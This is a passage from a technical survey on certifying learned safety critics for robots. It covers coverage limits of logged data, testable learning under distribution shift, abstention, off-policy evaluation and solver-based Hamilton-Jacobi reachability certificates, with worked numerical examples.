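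The two-state example from the lower bounds shows how these checks can fail. The log contains only state A, and the unknown cost is in state B. Each state is described by a single feature, whose value is nearly the same in both. After 1,000 transitions, the leverage score of B is therefore about 0.001, which suggests excellent coverage. The residuals on held-out data are zero. A density ratio would expose the problem, but only if the designer had samples from a deployment that reached B. Steier also notes that completeness, the other main assumption, can rarely be checked in practice.

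### Finding a good policy and proving that it is good

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) distinguishes *verifiable* from *unverifiable* learning. Both can produce a nearly optimal policy, but a verifiable method can also guarantee, with a stated confidence, that it has done so.

In their example, one action has an average reward 3ε higher than every other action, and the log contains many trials of this action and none of the others. A pessimistic method chooses it because the untried actions could be terrible, and the choice is correct. But the log would look the same if one of the untried actions were better. To guarantee with confidence 1 − δ that the choice is within ε of the best, a method needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² trials of every other action. With ten actions, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 1,200 trials for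 each of the other nine, ignoring constants.

Verification therefore also requires data about the alternatives, though not equally good data about all of them. In the systems Wagenmaker and Pacchiano study, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, a policy that falls short of the best by 0.5 needs only about 1% as much coverage as one that falls short by 0.05. This requirement is weaker than uniform coverage of all policies but stronger than the single-policy coverage that pessimism needs.

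A safety guarantee may need less coverage because it doesn't usually require the policy to be nearly optimal. In the example, the chosen action has been tried often enough to bound its failure rate, whatever the other actions do. Broad coverage is needed again if the designer has not settled on a policy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that evaluating many policies at once requires uniform coverage. This applies to a gate with an adjustable threshold, since each threshold produces a different policy.

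Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm, FTPedel, starts from the log and estimates which features each remaining policy would encounter. It then runs new trials to collect data on the poorly covered features and eliminates policies that are clearly worse. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano construct a case in which new trials alone take on the order of 1/ε² runs, but adding the log reduces this to about 1/ε^(8/5). At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs compared with about 1,600, again ignoring constants. The log alone can leave a shortfall of order √ε, or 0.1. FTPedel relies on the linear structure to estimate coverage from data, and a designer would have to justify that structure separately.

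### Testing unlabelled deployment inputs

A robot in use records plenty of sensor readings, but the true risk in each situation is much harder to obtain. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, asked what such unlabelled inputs can establish. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It then either rejects the deployment or accepts it and returns a model. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

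- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the model's error in deployment is at most a stated bound.
- *Completeness*: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness prevents a learner from satisfying the definition by always rejecting. But it applies only when there is no shift, so a valid learner may reject every deployment that differs from training, even if the difference is harmless.

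Checking directly that two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Klivans and colleagues instead test only the differences that matter to the functions being learned. One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of products of input variables. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match in training and deployment, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also nearly agree in deployment. For quadratic functions of the humanoid's 87 state variables and joint targets, the test compares about 2.7 million averages.

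Another method works for classifiers that separate safe from unsafe inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. The training data determine the boundary to within a small uncertainty, so the correct label is unknown only in a thin region. The learner then checks that few deployment inputs fall in that region.

For some simple-looking classes, any such test needs impractically many samples. Suppose the inputs are d yes-or-no fault indicators and adding a fault never reduces the danger. For an error of 0.1, Klivans and colleagues prove that every valid learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment samples once d is large enough. With 1,000 indicators, this is about 10¹². Learning this class without shift also takes a long time, but that time grows much more slowly, roughly as 2^√d.

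### Comparing feature covariances

Safety critics predict numbers, while that work concerned yes-or-no labels. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the framework to numerical predictions by neural networks. For bounded inputs, their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw reference inputs from both training and deployment. Reject if any deployment input lies outside the range of the training distribution.
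2. Fit a kernel predictor to the labelled training references. Its output is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to those references.
3. Describe every input by its similarities to all the references, from training and deployment alike. These similarities are its features.
4. Using fresh inputs, compute the average product of each pair of features, once for training and once for deployment. This gives two covariance matrices.
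5. Find the weighted sum of features whose mean square grows most from training to deployment. Reject if the growth exceeds a small tolerance; otherwise accept the predictor.

The proof compares the fitted predictor with an unknown function that performs well in both training and deployment. Both fit the training data, so they differ little on it. Their difference is approximately a weighted sum of the features. Nobody knows the weights, but step 5 checks every possible choice, so the difference must also be small in deployment.

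C bounds how much the mean square of any function can grow between the data and deployment. The quantity in step 5 measures that growth only for functions built from the chosen features, so it can be estimated from samples. The test is very strict. With an error parameter of 0.05, it rejects if any of these functions' mean squares grows by more than 0.005%, even with the most favourable constants. A policy that spends twice as much time near obstacles would probably fail. The same proof would work with a looser limit K, but the difference between the two functions could then grow by a factor of √K, as with C.

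The theorem also requires far more samples than anyone could collect in practice. With the error parameter and failure probability both set to 0.05 and every other constant at its minimum, the formula requires more than 10²² fresh inputs from each distribution. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Running time depends strongly on which networks the predictor must match. The table gives the exponential factor for bounded inputs, with unknown constants set to 1. Every case also has a factor that grows polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the labels.

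| Networks | Exponential factor | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | None; polynomial in 1/ε | – | – |
| A single ReLU unit | 2^(1/ε) | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Sigmoid networks of depth t, here t = 4 | 2^((ln 1/ε)^(t−1)) | 10⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| Depth t, k first-layer units, any activations of slope at most 1, here t = 2 and k = 10 | 2^(k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε) | 10³⁸¹ | 10¹⁹⁰⁴ |

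When inputs have light tails but no fixed range, the running time is the number of inputs raised to a power that grows with the required accuracy and the width of the first layer. This holds even for one hidden layer of sigmoid units.

The guarantee applies to the kernel predictor, not to a critic that the designer has already trained. To bound the critic's error too, the designer can estimate the root-mean-square difference between the two models in deployment, which requires no labels. By the triangle inequality, the critic's error is at most the kernel predictor's error plus this difference.

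### What the inputs cannot show

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a bound on average error. The bound can therefore support a probabilistic guarantee, but it gives no worst-case margin for the gate.

The bound also has three parts, opt + λ + ε. The term opt is the smallest training error that any network in the class achieves, and ε is the chosen excess. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single network achieves. Estimating λ requires deployment labels, which the learner doesn't have.

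Klivans and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a term of this kind. They consider two deployments with exactly the same inputs as the training data. The labels match training in the first deployment and are all reversed in the second. Completeness requires the learner to accept the first. Because the learner can't tell the two apart, it must also accept the second, where its model is wrong almost everywhere. The bound still holds there only because λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, since training provides no useful information about the second deployment.

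Worn brakes can make the situation shown in a familiar camera image more dangerous without changing the image. Retraining the policy can have the same effect, because a state's value depends on what the policy does next. If the old policy braked in some state and the new one accelerates, the correct label for that state changes.

Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2010 that adaptation to new inputs is impossible in general without some constraint on how the two sets of labels are related. Even when the labels are stable, λ is small only if a single network in the class fits them in both settings. A class may contain networks that fit each region separately but none that fits both.

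Noisy labels make the bound much weaker. Suppose each label records whether one run failed, and the true failure probability is always 5%. Even a perfect critic then has a root-mean-square discrepancy of 0.22 from the labels, so opt is 0.22, λ is 0.44, and the bound is at least 0.65, even though always predicting zero would give a discrepancy of only 0.22. If each label is instead the average of 100 simulated runs, and deployment labels are defined the same way, the bound falls to about 0.065 plus ε.

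A follow-up paper, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), removes one of the three terms in the earlier bound for yes-or-no labels. Its test compares the model with every candidate function in the class, measuring how often the two disagree on deployment inputs and subtracting the candidate's training error. If the result is at most ε for every candidate, the model's deployment error is at most λ + ε, though λ still cannot be observed. With no shift and a best possible error of 5%, this bound is 10% plus ε, compared with 15% plus ε for the earlier one.

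### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Rejecting a whole deployment is drastic if only a few inputs are unfamiliar. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, in which the learner returns a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs to classify. The selector may refuse at most a fraction ε of training inputs. In deployment, the probability that the selector accepts an input and the classifier mislabels it must also be at most ε. PQ learning allows any shift in inputs, but it assumes that one function in the class being learned correctly labels both the training and deployment inputs.

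This arrangement resembles a gate that passes refused inputs to a fallback. The selector can refuse any number of inputs, so if every deployment input is new, it may refuse them all and still satisfy the guarantee. Refusal protects people only if the fallback is safe on the refused inputs. The selector also depends on a sample of deployment inputs. Once it starts refusing inputs, the fallback changes which states come next, so the designer needs a new sample from the combined system.

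*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that can reject only whole deployments can be converted efficiently into one that refuses individual inputs. When the original learner rejects a deployment, its decision distinguishes training inputs from deployment inputs at least slightly. The conversion repeatedly strengthens this distinction and divides the inputs into regions. The new learner refuses inputs in regions that occur almost only in deployment, and uses the original learner's classifier in regions where the original learner accepts.

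Because of the equivalence, both kinds of learning are also computationally hard when nothing is assumed about the training distribution, even for flat boundaries. An efficient method would solve a problem in learning logical formulas that has been open for decades. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears for flat boundaries if the learner can choose inputs and request their labels before deployment, as a designer with an accurate simulator could.

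Learners can also tolerate small shifts, but with a weaker error guarantee. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a method that accepts shifts up to a chosen size θ. Its error bound is the sum of the deployment part of λ, (opt + the training part of λ)/(θ + ε), and 2(θ + ε). If opt and the training part of λ are each 0.01, the bound is at least 0.4 for any choice of θ and ε. The method is therefore useful mainly when the class fits the training data almost perfectly.

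*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to sequential decisions when the system's dynamics have changed. The learner imitates an expert and hands back control when it can no longer act reliably. The method suits a machine whose supervisor can take over in time.

### Reweighting logged runs

High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, tests a new policy without estimating which states it will visit. It reweights complete logged runs by importance sampling and computes a confidence bound on the new policy's average performance. A designer can require this bound to meet a target before deploying the policy.

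The weights are computable because a run's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same for both policies, so the transition probabilities cancel, and the designer needs only the probability that each policy assigns to each recorded action. The test therefore covers a change of policy but not a change of environment. Many robot controllers are deterministic, so their logs contain no runs in which they took a different action in the same state.

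Even with random actions, the weights become unstable as runs get longer. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. At 50 decisions a second, it reaches about 50 after two seconds and 330 million after ten. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion.

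If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, no logged run shows the consequences, and a weighted count of failures can be too low. A safer test estimates the probability of a safe run and computes a lower bound on it. Runs that the old policy could never produce add nothing to this estimate, so the test in effect counts them as failures. Poor coverage makes the test harder to pass but does not make it overstate safety. Like the earlier guarantees on average cost, this test can support a decision to deploy a policy but not the margin in a gate.

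### Declaring a shift budget

A designer could also state in advance how much shift the system is meant to withstand. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate of this kind. Its budget ρ limits the *Wasserstein distance* between training and deployment inputs, which is the average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The certificate assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Average loss in deployment is then at most the average loss in training plus ρ × L, where L is the steepest slope of the loss as the input changes. Software can bound L from the network's weights.

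If the average loss in training is 0.01, L is 2 and the budget is 0.05, the certificate gives 0.11. However, the proof contains an error. It compares the losses at two nearby inputs but uses the first input's labels for both, which ignores how the true cost changes between them.

The bound fails in a simple example. The true cost along a one-metre path is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The critic predicts 0 everywhere, so its slope is zero and L is zero. In training, 99.9% of inputs lie within a centimetre before the midpoint and the rest within a centimetre after it, which gives an average absolute error of 0.001. Deployment reverses these proportions. No input has to move more than two centimetres, and the cost at every position is unchanged, but the average error rises to 0.999 while the certificate still gives 0.001.

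For absolute error, the bound becomes valid again if we add ρ times K, the steepest slope of the true cost, from the earlier discussion of known slopes. We can't determine K from the network's weights or from samples, and in this example it is infinite.

The budget is also difficult to check. In one dimension, sorting two samples gives the exact distance between them, and Gokavarapu and colleagues use this in their worked example. In d dimensions, the error in estimating the distance between the underlying distributions generally shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples, so with 15 dimensions, ten times the precision can take 10¹⁵ times as many samples. And because the budget limits only the average distance, a budget of 0.05 allows 5% of inputs to move a full unit, which may be far enough to reach states unlike any in the training data.

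## Machine-checked error bounds for particular networks

The theorems on logged data describe what a training method can guarantee under assumptions about the data. A designer who knows the machine's equations of motion can instead check a particular trained network. The equations give the next state for any state and action, so the designer can compute the Bellman residual anywhere, including where there is no logged data. A bound on the residual over a whole region then bounds the worst-case error there, even though the true value function is unknown. This argument doesn't require coverage or completeness, and it works for any training method.

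### From residual to worst-case error

Suppose the residual Q̂ − TQ̂ lies between −s and s at every state and action in a region that the system never leaves. Let E be the largest value of |Q̂ − Q| in that region.

1. TQ̂ and TQ include the same immediate cost, so they differ only by γ times the average of Q̂ − Q at the next state and action. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so |TQ̂ − TQ| ≤ γE everywhere.
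2. Since Q = TQ, the error Q̂ − Q equals (Q̂ − TQ̂) + (TQ̂ − TQ).
3. The first bracket is at most s in size and the second at most γE, so E ≤ s + γE.
4. Rearranging gives E ≤ s/(1 − γ).

By Step 1, T is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two functions reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. This remains true if T uses the safest action at each step, because the minimums of two functions can't differ by more than the largest difference between the functions.

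The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same as in the bounds for logged data with perfect coverage.

A gate needs only one side of this bound. If TQ̂ − Q̂ ≤ s everywhere, the same steps give Q ≤ Q̂ + s/(1 − γ), which the margin rule uses. If the system can leave the region, the designer can count leaving as a failure. The upper bound on danger then still holds, but the gate becomes more cautious near the region's edges.

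### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Most work on machine-checked critics uses a continuous-time version of this argument. It starts with a function g(x) that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. (h(s) in *Safe Score Matching* has the opposite sign.) The value V(τ, x) is the lowest g that the system will reach in the next τ seconds, starting from x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the disturbances can force a failure within τ seconds.

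Let p be the gradient of V, which gives the direction in which V rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If the state moves with velocity f, then V changes at the rate p·f. The controller picks the action that makes this rate as high as possible, and the disturbance makes it as low as possible. The resulting rate is called the Hamiltonian, H(x, p). The value function satisfies

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, p), V − g} = 0, with V = g at τ = 0.

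At each point, either V equals g, meaning the present moment is the worst one, or V changes with the remaining time at the rate set by the system's motion. Classical programs solve this equation on a grid. With 100 points along each axis, a system with 13 state variables would need 10²⁶ points. A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but it generally doesn't satisfy the equation exactly.

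Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, give a short proof that converts a bound on this residual into a bound on the error. Suppose the network's output V̂ never exceeds g, equals g at τ = 0, and satisfies ∂V̂/∂τ − H ≤ δ everywhere. Subtracting δτ from V̂ leaves the gradient, and therefore H, unchanged, but lowers the time derivative by δ, which removes the excess. By the comparison principle, a standard result, a function that satisfies these conditions with δ = 0 can't exceed V, so V̂ − δτ ≤ V. A gate that treats every state with V̂ ≤ δτ as unsafe will therefore not miss any unsafe state. Over a horizon of one second, a residual bound of 0.05 requires a margin of 0.05. The horizon multiplies the residual bound, as 1/(1 − γ) does in discrete time.

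### Why a small average residual is not enough

Training usually minimises the average squared residual at sampled points, but this average can be tiny while the value error is large. For example, suppose the states of a system with 13 state variables all drift in the same direction along parallel lines, and the residual is 1 inside a tube around one of these lines and 0 elsewhere. If the tube is a tenth as wide as the region, it fills 10⁻¹² of the volume, so the root-mean-square residual is one millionth. But a system that starts in the tube stays in it, and the value error there grows by 1 for every second of the horizon.

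Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* that for a wide class of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, which describe optimal control without an adversary, a small average residual guarantees a small error only if the average uses a high enough power of the residual. The usual square is not enough in high dimensions, so they recommend training on the largest residual instead. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) warn in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that a network with a low mean loss can still have regions of high loss, so they add the largest loss in each batch to their training objective.

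Without a discount or a time limit, a residual that is small at every point may not give a finite bound on the value error. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, gives an example in which the state decays towards zero as e^(−t). The residual never exceeds an arbitrarily small δ, but along the path it shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, so its integral over all time is infinite, and so is the resulting error bound.

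Liu requires the residual at each state to be at most a fraction ε of the running cost there. The value error is the sum of the residuals along the path, and the value is the sum of the costs, so the error is at most ε times the true value. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a network of 400 hidden units, Liu proved ε = 0.00022 over the verified region. This also limits the total cost of a controller based on the network to about 0.044% above the optimum.

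### How a solver covers a whole region

A solver can prove a bound on the residual by showing that no counterexample exists. Interval arithmetic is one of the basic techniques. Suppose we want to prove that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.4 for every x between 0 and 1. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the product is at most 1, which is too high. If we split the range into halves, the bound on each half is 0.5, which is still too high. With quarters, the worst bound is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so four calculations prove the claim for every x in the range.

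The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. Cutting every axis into quarters gives 16 boxes in two dimensions, 67 million in thirteen and about 10³⁵ for the humanoid's 58 state variables. Practical solvers split only the boxes where their bounds are too loose, which saves a lot of work, but the worst case still grows exponentially.

The solver dReal, which CARe uses, handles formulas that contain sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly, so dReal allows a small numerical tolerance. If it reports no counterexample, the exact problem has none, but a counterexample it does report may only come close to violating the bound.

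CARe adds training points near each counterexample, retrains the network and runs the solver again. Its main test case is the *double integrator*, in which a controller sets the acceleration of a cart on a straight track. The aim is to find the states the cart can reach within one second, using a network with one hidden layer of 16 units.

| Attempted bound on the value error | Retraining before the check | Solver time | Result |
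|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s (initial training) | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

After the last counterexample, further training could not lower the loss enough, so 0.243 was the best proved bound. Finding a counterexample took minutes at most, while the longest proof took an hour and a half, because a proof has to rule out a counterexample at every point.

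An error of 0.243 is large for this problem. The initial set is the disc where x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 ≤ 0, with x₁ the position and x₂ the velocity. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.243 would increase the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86 and its area by almost half.

### A certificate for a critic from reinforcement learning

CARe needs a network trained directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj et al., 2026) extends the approach to a critic that learns partly from Bellman updates, as an ordinary safety critic does. The test system is again the double integrator, with acceleration between −1 and 1. The target is the band of positions x₁ within 0.5 of the origin. The running cost is −(0.5 − |x₁|) inside the band and zero elsewhere. The controller minimises the discounted total cost, so the true value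 is negative exactly where some sequence of actions can reach the target.

The network has two hidden layers of 40 units with sine activations. Solanki and colleagues trained it for 100,000 iterations, wrote it out as an exact formula and gave the formula to the solver dReal, which proved that the residual of the continuous-time equation is at most 0.1 for every position and velocity between −2.5 and 2.5. They do not report how long the proof took.

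They describe two ways to turn a residual into a value error:

- The continuous route divides the residual by the discount rate λ, which is 1 per second here. The resulting error bound is 0.1.
- The discrete route uses the contraction argument. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so γ = e^(−0.05), or about 0.951, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) is about 20.5.

The continuous and discrete residuals give nearly the same error bound, about 0.1. The discrete residual covers only 0.05 seconds of motion, so for small steps it is about 0.05 times the continuous residual. A continuous residual of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a discrete residual of about 0.005, which gives a bound of 20.5 × 0.005, or about 0.1. A discrete residual of 0.1 would give a bound of 2.05, four times the full range of the value function, but it would correspond to a much larger continuous residual. The solver ran only the continuous check.

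#### What an error of 0.1 can establish

Solanki and colleagues prove that the error bound gives inner and outer limits on the set of states that can reach the target. Every state with an estimate below −0.1 is in the set, and every state in the set has an estimate of at most 0.1. If the target is a failure zone, a designer would want to use the second result to show that states with estimates above 0.1 are safe.

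The second half excludes no states. The running cost is never positive, so the true value is never positive either. A network with an error of at most 0.1 therefore never outputs more than 0.1, so the outer set is the entire box and the certificate cannot show that any state is safe. A more accurate network would not help, because the threshold for the outer set equals the error bound, and the estimate never exceeds that bound.

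The outer set happens to be correct for this cart because, with no time limit, the cart can reach the target from anywhere. But the method would also return the whole region for a system in which most states are safe, because its value function equals zero in every safe state and leaves no room for a margin. CARe and ConDR avoid this problem because their value is positive in safe states and larger for states that stay further from failure.

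The inner set is more useful, especially if the target is a goal rather than a failure, but discounting excludes states that take too long to reach the target. A cart that needs t seconds to reach the band has a true value no lower than −0.5e^(−t). Beyond about 1.6 seconds, the value is closer to zero than the 0.1 margin, so even a perfectly accurate network would not certify the state.

#### What happens at the edges

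A residual check inside a box does not cover what happens outside it. The discrete route therefore assumes that every trajectory starting in the region is still there after each step. The cart violates this assumption because it leaves the box if it is moving right at the right-hand edge. From about a fifth of the states in the box, the cart eventually leaves even under full braking.

The theorem for the continuous route includes no separate condition at the edges of the region, but a residual check needs one. For example, suppose a cart always moves right at one metre per second and the region is the first metre of track. The target fills the second metre and has a running cost of −1. A network that outputs zero throughout the region has zero residual there. With λ = 1, however, the true value at the right-hand edge is about −0.63, because the cart is about to enter the target. Without an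 edge condition, the check would certify an error of zero when the actual error is 0.63.

Solanki and colleagues mention a boundary mismatch for problems without a time limit, the version they tested, but the solver checked only the residual. They also compared the network with a numerical solution and found differences of around 0.01, but that solution covers the same box, so it doesn't show what happens outside it. The solver proved a residual bound of 0.1, and inferring a value error of 0.1 from that still requires an argument about the edges.

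*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) gives such an argument for a related problem with random noise. The value in that problem is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. At the sides of the region, the lower estimate must be at most 0 and the upper estimate at least 1. The true value at the sides then lies between the two estimates whatever happens outside the region, and the comparison principle extends this to the interior. A similar fix should work for the double integrator, with −0.5 and 0 in place of 0 and 1.

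Another approach is to add an error term for when the system leaves the region. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) proves a bound in which this term is exponentially small. Liu instead works within a set of states that the controlled system provably never leaves.

### Proving a safe set without bounding the error

A gate doesn't need accurate values everywhere. It only needs a set of states that contains no failures and that some fallback policy can keep the system inside. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove this directly. In their notation, V̂ ≤ 0 means safe, and h ≤ 0 means that a state violates no constraint. The solver checks two conditions for every state in a box:

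- If V̂ ≤ 0 at a state, then h ≤ 0 there too.
- If V̂ ≤ 0 at a state, then V̂ ≤ 0 at the next state under the fallback policy.

Together, these conditions imply that a system never fails if it starts in the set, follows the fallback policy, and stays in the box that the solver searched. A gate can accept any action whose next state is in the set and otherwise use the fallback. Unlike the margin rule, this gives a guarantee even after the gate refuses every action. The estimates may still be far from the true values.

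The solver treats the conditions as a mixed-integer linear program, with one binary variable per ReLU unit to indicate whether its output is zero. If a network represents the dynamics, the second condition involves that network once and the critic twice. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 units, which makes 192 binary variables and up to 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Yang and colleagues reduce the number of combinations that occur by training nearby states to switch the same units on and off. They also search for counterexamples with a fast gradient method and run the full solver only when that search finds almost none.

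The method succeeded on all nine control tasks tested, which have two to six state variables. The final proof took between 0.5 and 312 seconds on an ordinary eight-core processor.

| Task | State variables | Retraining, including failed proofs | Final proof | Share of safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Cart with a balanced pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
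| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The robot arm has the most variables, but its dynamics are linear and its final proof took under six seconds. However, it needed 15 attempts, and the retraining shrank the accepted set until it contained only 40% of the safe states. The loop may not succeed on other systems, and Yang and colleagues list several ways it can fail, including by shrinking the accepted set to nothing.

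The robot dog task illustrates the benefit of the proof. In 2024, He and colleagues trained an unverified critic for this task and used it as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this critic rated as safe but that led to a violation of the distance constraint. Their verified critic rated the same state as unsafe.

A follow-up, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), keeps the same cycle of search, retraining and exact verification. It searches the state space for counterexamples more systematically, because a local gradient search can be a poor indicator of where failures occur.

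### Certifying one state at a time

Checking only the area around the machine's current state takes much less computation than checking a whole region. In *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) do this for a drone with 12 state variables that must overtake another drone and fly through a gate. They simulate the learned policy for 15 steps and record the planned actions. They then calculate how far the real path could drift from the simulated one, given any starting state within 0.1 of the current one and any disturbance up to a fixed size. If every possible path reaches the goal without breaking a constraint, they certify all of those starting states.

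The calculation uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how quickly two nearby paths can separate. If each step can increase a gap by 10%, an initial gap of 0.1 can grow to 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.7 after 30, even without disturbances. Li and colleagues also developed a method that gives tighter bounds by solving a series of optimisation problems. Both methods run about ten times a second.

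Neither method bounds the critic's error. The network only supplies a policy to test, and a bad policy would fail the test. In simulation, the drone succeeded from 88.9% of the starting states that the critic rated as safe and from 100% of the certified ones. For a highway overtaking task with 10 state variables, the figures were 99.2% and 100%.

Li and colleagues tested 50 certified starting states on the physical drone. It succeeded from all of them, excluding a few crashes that they attribute to low batteries and failures of the motion-tracking system. The certificate did not cover these problems because neither appears in the equations, but a guarantee for a deployed drone would need to cover both.

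Their paper also shows that the equations of motion can sometimes bound the slope of the true value, which samples cannot do. If γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1, the true value is no steeper than the functions that define the goal and the constraints. For example, if the Lipschitz constant is 1.01, γ has to be below about 0.99.

Checking neighbourhoods one by one does not scale to a whole region. Covering a 12-dimensional cube of side 1 with cubes small enough to fit inside balls of radius 0.1 requires about 10¹⁵ checks, or more than three million years at ten checks a second. The method is therefore most useful during operation, when the machine has to certify only the states it reaches.

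### The largest systems with proofs

The table compares the networks and run times. The times come from different computers, and Liu's verification used a data-centre graphics processor.

| Work | State variables | Hidden layers | What the check proves | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARe* | 2, plus time | One of 16 units | Value error of at most 0.243 | 5,537 s |
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 | Two of 40 | Residual of at most 0.1 | Not reported |
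| Liu | 2 | One of 800 | Value error of at most 0.014% | 654 s |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 to 6 | Two of 32 | A safe set, for a model of the system | 0.5 to 312 s |
| Li and colleagues | 10 and 12 | Not part of the check | Success from states near the current one | About 0.1 s |

The proofs of value error in this group cover systems with at most two state variables, and the proofs of a safe set cover systems with at most six, while Zhang and colleagues' humanoid has 58. Yang and colleagues also mention earlier certificates for systems with up to eight state variables, but those systems have a special form in which a single equation describes how one quantity and its derivatives change.

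Papers from the second half of 2026 have not closed this gap. Gim and colleagues completed a proof for a system with one state variable. They also trained networks for systems with three, four and ten variables, but compared the networks with reference solutions rather than certifying them. Givens and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 512 units on a 13-variable model of a quadrotor. They estimated the residual bound from random samples, and about 3% of the sampled points violated the inequality they wanted to hold everywhere.

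*Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) reports experiments in up to 1,024 dimensions and proves a pointwise error bound in terms of the residual and a few other quantities. However, it explicitly distinguishes such bounds from the quantities it computes on finite validation sets. A residual measured on a finite set could miss the kind of thin tube described earlier.

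### Known dynamics and a bounded region

All these proofs require equations for the system's motion and a bounded region to search. The critic in Nakamura and colleagues' bag-lifting task takes camera images as input, and no one has an exact formula for the next image. A solver could check such a critic against a learned model of the world, but the proof would apply only to that model.

When the dynamics are nonlinear, Yang and colleagues replace them with a fitted network that the solver can handle. For the robot dog, this network represents the robot and its controller together. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch with real robots and treat the fitted model as the system under study. If the real next state differs slightly from the model's prediction, a robot near the boundary of the verified set could leave that set.

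A margin can compensate for some of this mismatch. Givens and colleagues train the network to keep its residual at or below −ε instead of zero. If the real Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε everywhere, the residual under the real dynamics is still at most zero, and the network does not overestimate safety. For example, if the gradient of V̂ never exceeds 2 and the real velocity is always within 0.01 of the model's, a margin of 0.02 is enough. In their two-aircraft simulations, collision rates stayed level until the relative error in the aircraft's speeds was about as large as ε, then rose.

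Training towards this margin makes the gate more cautious. It lowers the ideal value function by at most ετ, which is 0.02 for ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon. The designer also needs evidence that the mismatch is at most ε throughout the region. As with the Lipschitz constant, finite measurements of the machine can't establish this without a further assumption.

### Why larger networks are hard to check

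Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm can find one, or rule one out, for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

The proof turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. The goal in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can calculate 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three variables is true and 0 if all are false. Adding these results across all clauses gives the number of true clauses, and extra units force each input to be 0 or 1. A program that could quickly tell whether the network's output ever reaches the total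 number of clauses could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

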